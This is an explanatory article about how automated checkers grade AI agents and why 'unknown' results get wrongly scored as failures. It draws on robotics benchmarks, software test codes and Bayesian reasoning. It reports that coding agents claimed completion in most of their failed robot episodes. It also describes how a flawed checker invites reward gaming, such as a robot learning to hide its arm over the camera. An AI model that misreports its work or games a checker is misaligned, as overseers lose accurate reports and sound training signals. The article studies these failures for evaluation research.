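# Unknown versus failure in automated verification of AI agents

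## What an automated checker sees and what it reports

Automated verification of AI agents is the use of a program to decide whether an agent did what a person asked. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model or another trained model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as booking a flight, repairing software or moving a robot arm. Developers let agents attempt tasks thousands of times, far more often than people can watch, so they also use software to grade the attempts. That software relies on what the cameras, sensors and logs recorded, and sometimes the recording does not show whether the agent succeeded. Much grading software has no way to distinguish this unknown result from a failure.

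A few words recur from here on. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. A *criterion* is one requirement on the run, such as "the order is in the shop's database". The *checker* is the program or model that judges the run. It works from *evidence*, meaning the recorded images, logs, sensor readings and system state, and it returns a *verdict*. Other writers use other names. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, a run is a "trial" and a checker a "grader"; roboticists tend to write "verifier" or "success detector". Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 checkers for robots and define one as a mapping:

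(context, candidate) ↦ score

The context contains the observations and the goal, and the candidate is the behaviour being judged. The score may be true or false, a number, or something more detailed.

An agent's own report is not enough to verify its work, because the report can differ from the state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that may write that it has booked your flight when the database holds no reservation. In *RUIBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that operate robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. The camera images often showed the failure plainly.

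### A mug, a drawer and three criteria

Suppose that someone tells a robot to put a mug in a drawer and close it. A fixed camera films the scene, and a sensor in the gripper measures how hard the fingers squeeze. The run has to meet three criteria:

1. The mug is in the drawer.
2. The drawer is closed.
3. The grip force stayed below 20 newtons (roughly the weight of two litres of water), so that the mug does not crack.

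The robot carries the mug over the open drawer. As its fingers open, its forearm blocks the camera's view of the drawer, which roboticists call occlusion. By the time the arm pulls back, it has pushed the drawer shut, and the mug is not visible in the image. The force sensor also stops sending data for two seconds in the middle of the grasp.

What a checker can conclude about this run depends on the kind of checker. The simplest is a script that reads the state of a system directly. WebArena, a set of browser tasks for agents, uses scripts to confirm in the back end that an order exists. OSWorld, which covers a whole operating system, uses them to inspect files, settings and databases after the agent has finished. In a robot simulator, a script can look up the mug's coordinates even if an arm is hiding the mug. A real kitchen has no coordinates to look up, and Wan and colleagues list this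 kind of true-or-false check on the final state as "simulation only".

Even in a simulator, a script can check the wrong thing. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the scripts of three simulated robot benchmarks and found 61 defects across 49 tasks. In one benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, the main cause was that scripts read the commanded gripper position instead of the fingers' actual position. In a case staged for the audit, the robot held a computer mouse 21 cm above its target stand. The script recorded a success one simulation step after the open command, while the mouse was still between the fingers.

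A second kind of checker is a language model that reads the log of a run. It can handle tasks for which nobody could write an exact rule, but it has access only to the log. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the log may omit an agent's effects on files, databases or screens, which the model then cannot check. For the mug, the log might contain a line such as "gripper opened", which again records a command or a motor position and doesn't show where the mug is.

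A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can also serve as the checker. It receives the instruction and the recording of the run and judges whether the task succeeded. This is the natural choice for a real robot, but it is weak in cases like the occluded mug, and it may be unable to check criterion 3 at all. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen of these checkers on recordings from fourteen public sources. Four of the sources had also recorded force or sound, but the checkers received only images and the instruction. A checker given only those inputs could not judge the grip force even if the sensor had worked perfectly.

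### Why neither answer is right

Criterion 2 gives no trouble. In the last frame the drawer front sits flush with the cabinet, and the answer is yes.

For criterion 1, two versions of the run could produce identical recordings. In one, the mug drops into the drawer. In the other, it catches the rim and falls behind the cabinet, out of the camera's view. A deterministic checker gives the same verdict for both, so whether it answers "yes" or "no", it will be wrong about one of them. A checker with some randomness would spread its errors across both versions without removing them. The mug either is in the drawer or isn't, but the recording gives no grounds for choosing between the two answers. Someone who knows that this robot rarely misses might guess "yes", and that could be a good guess, but it would be based on the robot's other runs rather than on this recording.

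Criterion 3 applies to every instant of the grasp, so a single reading of 23 newtons would show that it failed, whatever else the sensor missed. Readings below 20 newtons cannot show that it passed if some readings are missing. At 50 readings a second, a two-second gap leaves out 100 values. If the sensor read 12 newtons before the gap and 13 after it, the fingers may have held steady throughout, or they may have tightened to 30 newtons when the mug slipped and then eased off.

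More cameras reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *PROVE* (2026), a method for grading mobile robots, gives a vision-language model 18 images, from three cameras at six moments near the end of the run. It does this partly so that a gripper blocking the view of an object isn't mistaken for one still holding it. However, the output is still 0 or 1, and a 1 requires every condition to be positively confirmed, so an object that all three cameras miss is reported as a failure. The extra cameras might not help with the mug, because the drawer is shut by the final frames and hides its contents from every side.

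### Where the yes-or-no question came from

Software tests gave pass-or-fail verdicts long before AI agents existed, but the form that vision checkers now use took shape in 2023. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated detecting a robot's success as visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture or a clip. They further trained Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, on short clips with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Human raters had marked the moment of success in each recording, and the correct answer was "yes" only for clips that ended in frames of success and "no" for the rest.

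The format had two advantages. The team could use one recipe for a simulated household, a robot arm that inserted and removed gears, and first-person videos of people doing chores, whereas earlier practice was to design a detector for each setting. The Flamingo version also lost less accuracy when the team switched from the front camera to the back camera on the gear tasks. It lost fewer than 10 percentage points, while detectors built for those tasks lost 10 to 50.

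The format had no "can't tell" answer, so no training example carried one. When raters disagreed about a run, a majority vote decided the label, and the disagreement went unrecorded. Raters disagreed often enough in the household setting that Du and colleagues put human-level accuracy there at about 88%. A poor view or a vague instruction may have caused the disagreement.

Some recent checkers still report only success or failure. In *RADAR* (2026), a system that generates robot training data, one model describes the scene after each attempt and a second reduces the description to True or False. Even if the first model reports that the gripper is hiding the block, the second must choose one of those two answers. Some newer designs allow a third answer. *WorldFailBench* (2026), for example, includes the option "unjudgeable" in its instructions to the judge.

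### Counting the errors

A checker gives a *false pass* when it passes a run that failed, and a *false fail* when it fails a run that succeeded. Statisticians call these false positives and false negatives, and Song and colleagues call them phantom successes and silent failures.

*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts robot video, provides a convenient worked example. Its developers wanted a vision-language model to score runs with a 0 or a 1, and first tried it on 100 real clips that people had already labelled, 50 successes and 50 failures. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

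| Human label | Checker: pass | Checker: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Success (50 clips) | 33 | 17 false fails |
| Failure (50 clips) | 5 false passes | 45 |

The checker was right on 33 of 50 successes, or 0.66, and on 45 of 50 failures, or 0.90. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, here 0.78. It equals plain accuracy in this case (78 of 100 clips) because there were as many successes as failures, but the two measures can differ when one outcome is more common. If 90 of 100 runs failed, a checker that always answers "fail" would be right on 90 of them, but its balanced accuracy would be the average of 0 and 1, or 0.50, the same as expected from random guessing.

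Two of the thirteen checkers that Navasardyan and colleagues tested answered "failure" almost regardless of the recording. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, got a perfect score on a collection containing only failures but averaged 0.51 on collections that mixed successes and failures. The best of the thirteen averaged 0.77, though *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% for a newer judge on a robot model that the judge had seen in training.

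Balanced accuracy counts a wrong guess about a hidden object, such as the mug, as the same error as misreading a clear picture. It also counts a lucky guess about a hidden object as a correct verdict.

### What a wrong verdict does

Navasardyan and colleagues name four uses for these verdicts: ranking robot control models, rewarding them in training, filtering training data, and deciding whether to retry. They observe that the surrounding system typically takes the verdict as the truth in each case.

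**Benchmark scores.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare agents, and its score is usually the share of runs that pass. False passes raise the score and false fails lower it. Song and colleagues repaired the defective scripts and scored the same runs again. For VPP, a control model on the RoboDojo benchmark, 9.1% of the verdicts changed, all from fail to pass, raising its success rate from 30.0% to 39.1%. On another benchmark, most of the changes were from pass to fail. Averages can hide large changes on single tasks. In a task that required pressing a bell, the model X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% because the old script had passed runs in which the gripper stopped above the bell, while a rival kept all its successes. The order of the models stayed the same on all three benchmarks, so the errors had affected the absolute scores more than the rankings. Bugs in a task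 can also lower an agent's performance, and the UK's AI Security Institute gives that as one reason to read the logs of runs as well as the pass rate.

**Training rewards.** In reinforcement learning an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the reward is wrong, nearly all of them on language models, so the carry-over to robots is a matter of inference. Write ρ⁺ for the rate of false passes among failed attempts and ρ⁻ for the rate of false fails among successful ones. A failed attempt then earns ρ⁺ on average and a successful one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is what the agent learns from:

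J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With the *OSCAR* figures, J = 1 − 0.10 − 0.34 = 0.56, a little over half the signal that a perfect checker would give. Random errors usually slow learning, but errors that the agent can cause are far more dangerous. In one arithmetic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and true accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A checker that passes the mug whenever the view is blocked has the same type of flaw, since the robot could learn to hold its arm in front of the camera. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) therefore warns against rating a checker by its average error rate before training. False fails do less obvious harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rigid rules reject many valid answers in mathematics,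 so the agent learns nothing from getting them right.

**Data filters.** Developers also use verdicts to choose which recorded runs a robot should imitate. For their gear tasks, Du and colleagues trained control models only on the demonstrations that Flamingo had classed as successes, and got success rates of 55% to 75% over 20 trials per task. In such a pipeline, a false pass adds a botched run to the training examples, and a false fail removes a good one. Losing good runs does little harm if it happens at random. It does more harm if the checker discards every run in which the arm approaches from the camera's side, because the robot then never learns that approach.

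**Retries.** A robot needs to know whether to repeat a step or move on. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), Google's announcement of a model for this kind of supervision, lists knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics. A robot told to put away a mug will reopen the drawer and search for the mug after a false fail, but will move on and leave the mug behind the cabinet after a false pass.

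Allowing more attempts does not make a checker's passes more reliable. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, a checker with the error rates from the table passes about 13 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures, so only about 62% of its passes are genuine. A robot that starts afresh after every "fail" and stops at the first "pass" therefore ends with the mug in the drawer about 62% of the time, whether the limit is fifty attempts or a thousand. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same kind of ceiling in programs written by language models, where no amount of extra computing raised it.

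## Failure, unknown, check error and not applicable

When a checker with only two answers withholds a pass, any of four things may lie behind it:

- *Failure*: the check ran to its end, and the evidence shows that the run did not meet the criterion.
- *Unknown*: the check ran to its end, and the evidence fits both a run that met the criterion and a run that did not.
- *Check error*: the check broke off before it reached an answer, so its output carries no information about the run.
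- *Not applicable*: the situation that the criterion concerns never came up in the run.

The verdict on criterion 2 would have been "failure" if the last frame had shown the drawer open. The verdict on whether the mug is in the drawer is "unknown". A check error would occur if the program that reads the force log crashed on a damaged file before comparing any reading with the 20-newton limit. The three criteria apply to every attempt, so an example of "not applicable" needs a fourth, such as a requirement that the robot stop moving if the mug falls outside the drawer. That criterion would not apply to a run where the camera plainly shows the mug landing in the drawer.

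A little notation makes the line between failure and unknown exact. Let E be the evidence, and let W(E) be the set of all courses of events that would have left precisely that evidence. For a criterion that applies, the verdict is then:

- pass, if the criterion is met in every member of W(E);
- failure, if it is met in no member of W(E);
- unknown, if it is met in some members and not in others.

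W(E) includes one course of events in which the mug drops into the drawer and another in which it falls behind the cabinet. Taken literally, the definition would make nearly every verdict unknown, because a faulty camera could in principle produce any picture. Working checkers therefore have to leave far-fetched possibilities out of W(E), and deciding which ones to leave out is a matter of judgement.

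Each pair of verdicts has its own test:

| To separate | Ask |
|---|---|
| Failure and unknown | Could a run that met the criterion have left the same evidence? If so, unknown. |
| Failure and check error | Did the checker get as far as comparing the evidence with the criterion? If not, check error. |
| Failure and not applicable | Did the situation that the criterion concerns come up? If not, not applicable. |
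| Unknown and check error | Would a repaired checker, given the same evidence, still be unable to choose? If so, unknown. |
| Unknown and not applicable | Does the evidence rule out that the situation came up? If so, not applicable. If it leaves the matter open, unknown. |
| Check error and not applicable | Did a completed check establish that the situation never came up? If so, not applicable. |

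A check error is provisional, since a repaired checker may return any of the other verdicts. The checker must also have visibly broken down. The RoboTwin scripts that read the commanded gripper position ran to completion, so their wrong answers were false passes rather than check errors.

The fourth criterion is unknown in the actual mug run. After releasing the mug, the robot pushed the drawer shut. If the mug was in the drawer, the rule about stopping did not apply, and if it was behind the cabinet, the robot broke the rule. Logicians usually count an "if" statement as true when its condition isn't met, and a checker built on that convention would report a pass whenever the mug landed safely. A robot that never dropped anything would then pass this criterion every time, even if nobody had seen its stopping routine work.

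### Three ways to lack evidence

A verdict can be unknown because no instrument captured the evidence. The force sensor sent nothing for two seconds, and no later analysis can recover the 100 missing readings. The remedy is a better sensor for the next run.

In other cases the evidence exists but is unclear. Suppose one frame shows a pale strip between the robot's fingers that could be the mug's handle or the edge of the drawer. A person or a stronger model may be able to tell which it is from the same frame.

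The checker may also not have used all the available evidence. A second camera's recording might be stored on a disk, or the robot's log might contain a motor reading that nobody passed to the checker, like the force and sound recordings in *FailBench*. The remedy is to fetch the missing evidence, and a better model would not help without it.

The two open criteria in the mug run differ in whether they can still be checked. The mug is still where it landed, so someone can open the drawer and look. The grasp is over, so nobody can inspect it now unless another instrument recorded it. A useful checker includes the reason for an "unknown" result, because "unknown" alone would hide this difference.

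### Result codes in software testing

Software testers ran into these distinctions long before anyone graded AI agents. POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like operating systems, includes a standard numbered 1003.3 for the tests that check conformity with the others. It defines five result codes. DejaGnu, a testing framework from the free-software project GNU, implements all five, and GNU explains them in the DejaGnu manual:

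| Code | Meaning | Nearest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | The test showed that the required behaviour occurs. | Pass |
| FAIL | The test showed that it does not occur. | Failure |
| UNRESOLVED | The result is indeterminate, and a person has to look at it. | Unknown or check error |
| UNTESTED | Nobody has written a real test yet. | None of them |
| UNSUPPORTED | The system lacks an optional feature, or the test environment cannot run the test. | Not applicable, for an optional feature |

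FAIL covers only what the test case showed about the software, so a breakdown of the framework needs another code. The GNU manual lists four reasons for an UNRESOLVED result: the test was interrupted, produced no clear result, depended on an earlier test that failed, or was set up incorrectly. UNRESOLVED thus combines unknown with check error, which is workable because a person investigates in both cases. According to the manual, a test run isn't finished until every UNRESOLVED has become a PASS or a FAIL.

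Two of DejaGnu's rules guard against silent mistakes. A test that did not run must still report UNRESOLVED, so that it doesn't disappear from the results. When the framework has a severe error, it converts the next PASS or FAIL into UNRESOLVED because, according to GNU's *Core Internal Procedures*, an automatic verdict "cannot be trusted" after such an error.

UNSUPPORTED is the most ambiguous of the five codes, because GNU uses it both for an optional feature that a system doesn't have, where there is nothing to test, and for a bare circuit board that cannot run the test program. If a robot has no force sensor, UNSUPPORTED would be a natural code for criterion 3, but a reader might take it to mean that grip force didn't matter in that run. The mug can still crack, so the correct verdict is unknown.

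JUnit, a testing tool for Java, and the many tools modelled on it popularised a simpler distinction. A test usually reports a *failure* when one of its assertions does not hold and an *error* when an unexpected exception stops it. A script that finds the drawer open reports a failure, and one that can't open the log file reports an error. A JUnit error is a broader category than a check error because it covers exceptions from the program under test as well as from the test's own code.

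### How TTCN-3 combines verdicts

The telecommunications industry went further and fixed what happens when several verdicts meet. ETSI (2021), a European standards body, publishes the standard for TTCN-3, a language for testing communication systems. A TTCN-3 test can consist of several components that run in parallel. Each keeps a local verdict, which starts as *none* and can become *pass*, *inconc* (inconclusive) or *fail*. When a component ends, the test system merges its verdict into the verdict for the whole test by these rules:

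| Verdict that a component reports | Overall verdicts that it replaces |
|---|---|
| fail | any of the other three |
| inconc | pass or none |
| pass | only none |
| none | no other verdict |

The table amounts to a ranking. Put the verdicts in the order none < pass < inconc < fail, and the result is always the higher of the two:

merged verdict = max(current verdict, new verdict)

Suppose a separate component checks each of the three criteria for the mug. The overall verdict starts as none and becomes pass when the drawer component reports pass. The mug component then reports inconc, which replaces the pass. The force component, with its two-second gap, also reports inconc, so the verdict does not change and the run ends as inconclusive.

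Suppose the force log contains a reading of 23 newtons. The force component reports fail, and the run fails even though nobody knows where the mug is. That is the right result when a run has to meet every criterion, because finding the mug could no longer make the run pass. The components can finish in any order, since a maximum doesn't depend on order.

The ranking can hide a missing check because none, the lowest verdict, never overrides a pass. If the force component ended without setting a verdict, its value would still be none, and a run with the mug safely in view would pass even though nothing had checked the grip. Test writers can use none for a criterion that did not apply, but an oversight produces the same value. DejaGnu avoids this problem by requiring every test to report something.

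The TTCN-3 rule also prevents a verdict from improving. If the mug component has reported inconc and someone then opens the drawer and finds the mug, a new pass would leave the inconc in place. This is sensible when merging verdicts on different criteria, since a pass for the closed drawer should not cancel doubt about the mug. It would be a mistake when revising the verdict on one criterion after better evidence arrives, as GNU expects people to do with an UNRESOLVED test. A checker that supports both operations needs to keep the verdict on each criterion separately and recompute the overall verdict after a revision.

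The fifth value, *error*, is outside the ranking. Only the test system can set it, to show that the test itself went wrong, and no other verdict can override it. If the force component has already found 23 newtons and the mug component then hangs until the timer for the whole test expires, the final result is error. The failure remains only in the log, where ETSI requires each component's verdict to appear when the component ends. The rule is cautious because a fault in one part of a test system may have corrupted the rest. In the mug test, it discards a valid failure verdict unless the fault could also have affected the force readings.

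### What current agent checkers report

Recent checkers for AI agents make fewer of these distinctions than older testing tools do. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. One model picks out the milestones a task requires, such as reaching the camera preview and then taking the photo. Another examines the screenshots before and after each milestone and returns 1 or 0. A reviewer model then looks for gaps, including milestones that rest on the agent's description of an action and lack visual confirmation, and sends its queries back for another look. Finally, a judge scores the whole run 1 or 0.

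The process can register that evidence is weak, but the result does not record that doubt. When the milestones remain borderline, the judge leans towards 0. Li and colleagues prefer a wrong 0 to a wrong 1 because a false pass in training reinforces bad behaviour. A trainer who receives a 0 therefore cannot tell if the agent made a visible mistake or if the screen was inconclusive. On 1,409 recorded runs, the method was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than ZeroGUI, which judges from the last few screens.

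In their comparison, GPT-5-mini used with DigiRL, another existing method, gave none of the 1,409 runs a pass, although 700 had succeeded. Those verdicts alone don't show whether the model found faults in every run or merely lacked grounds to pass them.

A third label does appear in research on agents that check their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. For every recording, three language models located the first complete solution and classified the agent's subsequent check of it:

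- *exposes_error*, if the check brought a defect to light;
- *supports_pass*, if the check found what it was looking for and exposed no defect;
- *no_effective_result*, if the check did not complete or gave nothing usable.

On average, 0.64% of the attempted checks, or about one in 150, received the last label, and the rest gave a usable outcome. None of the ten agents had a share above 1.22%. The exact rate is uncertain because, on 20 recordings with labels corrected by people, the three models gave fully correct classifications only 77% to 87% of the time.

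The agents often lacked the evidence to know whether they had succeeded. Luo and colleagues also rebuilt each first solution in a fresh environment and ran the official test on it. The solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases where the agent's check exposed an error, but right in only 51.52% of cases where the check raised none. Much of this gap comes from checks that tested too little. The labelling instructions count a successful check as *supports_pass* even if it covers only one requirement, such as whether a file exists. In the mug example, seeing that the drawer is closed would earn that label, although in the terms used here it is a pass on criterion 2 and leaves the other two criteria unknown. The 0.64% therefore measures how often a check yielded nothing, mostly because of check errors, and not how often the agent's evidence left the task unsettled.

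Luo and colleagues handled their own check errors more carefully. Of 2,549 attempted reconstructions, 51 failed or gave an invalid test result. They excluded these and reported the number for each model, instead of counting them as wrong solutions.

Vally, an evaluation tool from Microsoft, takes the cruder approach of recording a check error as a failure by default. According to *Grader*, the documentation page for Vally's language-model judge, the tool retries a call to the judge up to twice, with growing pauses, if the call fails because of a rate limit or a temporary fault. If all three attempts fail, it returns a failed result with a score of 0 and puts the error message in the evidence field, so that one fault doesn't stop the whole evaluation. Some other tools let the judge report that it can't decide, as with Autorubric's CANNOT_ASSESS answer, but that wouldn't help here because the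 judge never answered.

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, that the judge makes no mistakes when it works, and that its calls fail for 5% of runs regardless of outcome. If those runs are scored as failures, the expected number of passes is 0.95 × 80 = 76, so the agent appears to lose four percentage points because of server errors unrelated to its performance. The evidence field shows the cause, but a program that reads only the scores can't detect it, and an equally good agent tested on a day with fewer errors would score higher. Keeping the evaluation running when a call fails is a good aim, but a separate error value would achieve it equally well.

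### A timeout

A run may involve several time limits, and the verdict depends on which one is exceeded. If a robot is told to put a mug away within 60 seconds and is still carrying it at 60, the robot has failed. If the vision model that judges the recording does not answer in time, the result is a check error.

A limit imposed by the laboratory rather than the task can make a result hard to score. Suppose a scheduler stops every robot after 60 seconds to free the table, and the last frame shows the drawer open. Criterion 2 as written is a failure, because the drawer is not closed. Whether the robot would have closed it with another ten seconds is unknown. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether the score measures what the robot did within the limit or what it would have done with more time.

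ETSI classifies timeouts in two ways. Under its core standard, a test that overruns its overall timer gets the verdict error. *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, ETSI's shared code library for test writers, sets the verdict to inconc (inconclusive) when a step inside the test reports a timeout. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, is meant to avoid the question by giving agents a flat eight hours per task. Its developers report that the leading models now rarely or never reach the limit.

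### A crash from exhausted memory

Agents that write software work inside a container, a closed-off software environment with its own share of a machine's processor and memory. If the container runs out of memory, the system kills it, which ends the attempt. The agent may have caused this by starting something too large, or the evaluator may have set the memory limit too low.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from Anthropic, reports an experiment on how much this matters. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that up to 6% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were failing on their machines because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Their system guaranteed each container the memory that the benchmark specified and killed it if it used more, even briefly. The benchmark's leaderboard ran on a more lenient system. The engineers then ran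 the whole benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap, with the same Claude model, tasks and surrounding software.

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No change beyond noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

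Up to three times the specification, the extra memory prevented crashes without detectably raising the score. The engineers saw in the data that most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Counting those crashes as failures therefore did little harm to the score, although it misidentified their cause. Above three times the specification, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. The memory setting had begun to change the difficulty of the test. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. With five times the memory, scores over 227 problems with ten attempts each rose by 1.54 points.

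An agent's choices can affect whether its container runs out of memory. In the bn-fit-modify task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container is killed during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents implement the mathematics with only the standard library, which needs far less memory.

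If the task states a memory limit and the agent crashes because it exceeds that limit, the result is a failure. If the crash happened because another program on the machine used up the memory, the result is a check error, because the test environment cut the attempt short. If no log shows which process was responsible, it is unknown whether the crash was a failure or a check error. An evaluator who has the agent's commands can replay them with the intended resources and see whether the crash recurs.

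For bn-fit-modify, though, a replay would give different results under different resource limits, so someone has to specify the intended limit. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish two resource figures for each task, the guaranteed amount and the level at which the system kills the container, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until evaluators document and match their settings. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

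### A clear view and a disputed meaning

Suppose that the camera shows everything and the drawer stands 4 millimetres open because the mug's handle is in the way. One person calls the drawer closed and another does not. Another camera would not settle the disagreement, because both people can already see the gap. METR, which evaluates AI agents, has also had runs whose meaning was disputed.

None of the four verdicts fits. The check completed, the criterion applies, and the evidence is complete. We can't judge whether a run that met the criterion could have left the same evidence unless we already know what meeting it involves. Labeling the case "unknown" would lead an engineer to look for a better camera when the problem is the criterion's wording. The case needs its own label, or at least a recorded reason. Otherwise the dispute is lost from the record, as the raters' disagreements were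 in the household recordings of Du and colleagues.

Once someone has decided that a gap under 5 millimetres counts as closed, the old recordings can be regraded without new runs. Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show whether regrading is enough. A change to the agent's tasks or resources raises the first number, and everyone must run the agents again. A change to the checker, such as relaxing a rule that was too strict, raises the second number, and the saved runs only need new grades.

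## When not seeing something is evidence that it is absent

Many verdicts are based on not finding something in the evidence. A checker sees no mug on the table and concludes that the robot put it away, or finds no order in a database and concludes that the agent never placed one. The strength of such a conclusion depends on how likely the checker would have been to find the mug or the order if it had been there.

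Suppose for now that the robot can fail only by leaving the mug on the table and that, based on its record, it has a 0.6 chance of success. In 100 runs, we would expect 60 mugs in the drawer and 40 on the table. If the camera has a clear view, the checker might spot a mug on the table 95% of the time, so it would find 38 of the 40 and miss 2. It would therefore see no mug on the table in 62 runs, 60 of which are successes. So when the checker sees no mug there, the chance of success rises from 0.6 to about 0.97.

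If the arm blocks most of the table, the checker might spot a mug there only 10% of the time. It finds 4 of the 40 mugs and misses 36, so it sees no mug in 96 of the 100 runs, of which 60 are successes. The chance of success in those runs is about 0.63, barely higher than the 0.60 before the checker looked.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers both cases. Let p be the chance of success before looking and d the chance of spotting a mug that is on the table. If the checker never reports a mug that isn't there, then:

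P(success | no mug seen) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Not seeing the mug multiplies the odds of success by

P(not seen if absent) / P(not seen if present) = 1 / (1 − d)

This factor is 20 with the clear view and 1.1 with the blocked one. At d = 0 it is 1, so not seeing something is no evidence that it is absent.

The factor measures how much evidence this recording adds, separately from the robot's track record. A robot that succeeds in 97% of its runs has a 0.97 chance of success even when the camera is fully blocked, and a checker that reports only the final probability would make the blocked camera look the same as the clear view.

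The mug can also fall behind the cabinet, where the camera never sees it. If 30 of the 40 failures leave the mug on the table and 10 drop it behind the cabinet, not seeing the mug in a clear view of the table raises the chance of success only to 0.84. Even a perfect view could not raise it above 60 in 70, or 0.86. The value of d has to be averaged over all the ways to fail, including those nobody thought to cover with a camera.

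More frames don't necessarily help. If each of 50 frames gave an independent 10% chance of spotting the mug, the chance of missing it in all of them would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the checker could be almost certain of success. But if the arm hides the same part of the table throughout, the 50 frames may provide little more evidence than one.

An evaluator can estimate d by deliberately leaving mugs on the table and counting how many the checker misses. Even if it misses none in a small test, its true miss rate may not be near zero. *Missing data as data* cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in n observations, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. After 20 staged runs without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 15%, which would put the chance of success at 0.91 instead of near 1. The staged runs also have to include the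 arm positions that occur in real runs.

### "Negative" trials in medicine

Medical researchers have long made the mistake of treating a weak search that finds nothing as evidence that nothing is there. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Usually such a trial has only failed to find evidence of a difference.

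One trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they were looking for existed. By the usual convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore about 95% either way, so the factor from Bayes' rule is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the non-significant result was not evidence for or against that difference.

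Such mistakes can delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe a review of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most of the trials looked "negative" individually.

A null result can be good evidence of no effect if the study was capable of finding one. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, writes that many biologists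 still read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, and recommends that they use Bayes factors and similar methods.

### What a missing record means

The same question arises when a program queries a database, and the program can settle it by rule. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two assumptions that a program can make about a missing fact. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a fact is false if the database neither contains nor implies it. Under the *open-world assumption*, such a fact is unknown unless the database implies that it is false. In Reiter's example, an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse. He concludes that the flight does not go there, because an airline lists all its flights.

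Reiter also gives a small table showing which of four teachers teach which of three students. It has entries for 4 of the 12 possible pairs. When asked who does not teach student B, a closed-world program returns the two teachers with no entry for B. An open-world program returns nobody, because the table contains no facts about who does *not* teach B. Recording the 8 negative facts would solve this, but in most databases the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption removes the need to record them. Reiter adds the condition that the database must have no gaps in what it covers. If nobody knows whether a certain teacher has a certain student, the missing entry cannot be taken to mean "no".

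In terms of the mug example, the closed-world assumption sets d to 1, meaning that the record would certainly contain the fact if it were true. The open-world assumption leaves d unspecified, so a fact missing from the record may be true or false.

Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a closely related rule that lets a logic program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that all conclusions reached by this rule follow from a "completed" database, one whose definitions cover every case. A checker that returns "failure" because it finds no proof that the mug is in the drawer is applying this rule to an incomplete recording.

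The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the checker can prove that the mug is either in the drawer or behind the cabinet, but cannot prove which. Because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false, it concludes that the mug is in neither place, which contradicts what it has proved. Reiter gives the abstract version of this example and proves that the problem cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted kind of statement that excludes "either A or B".

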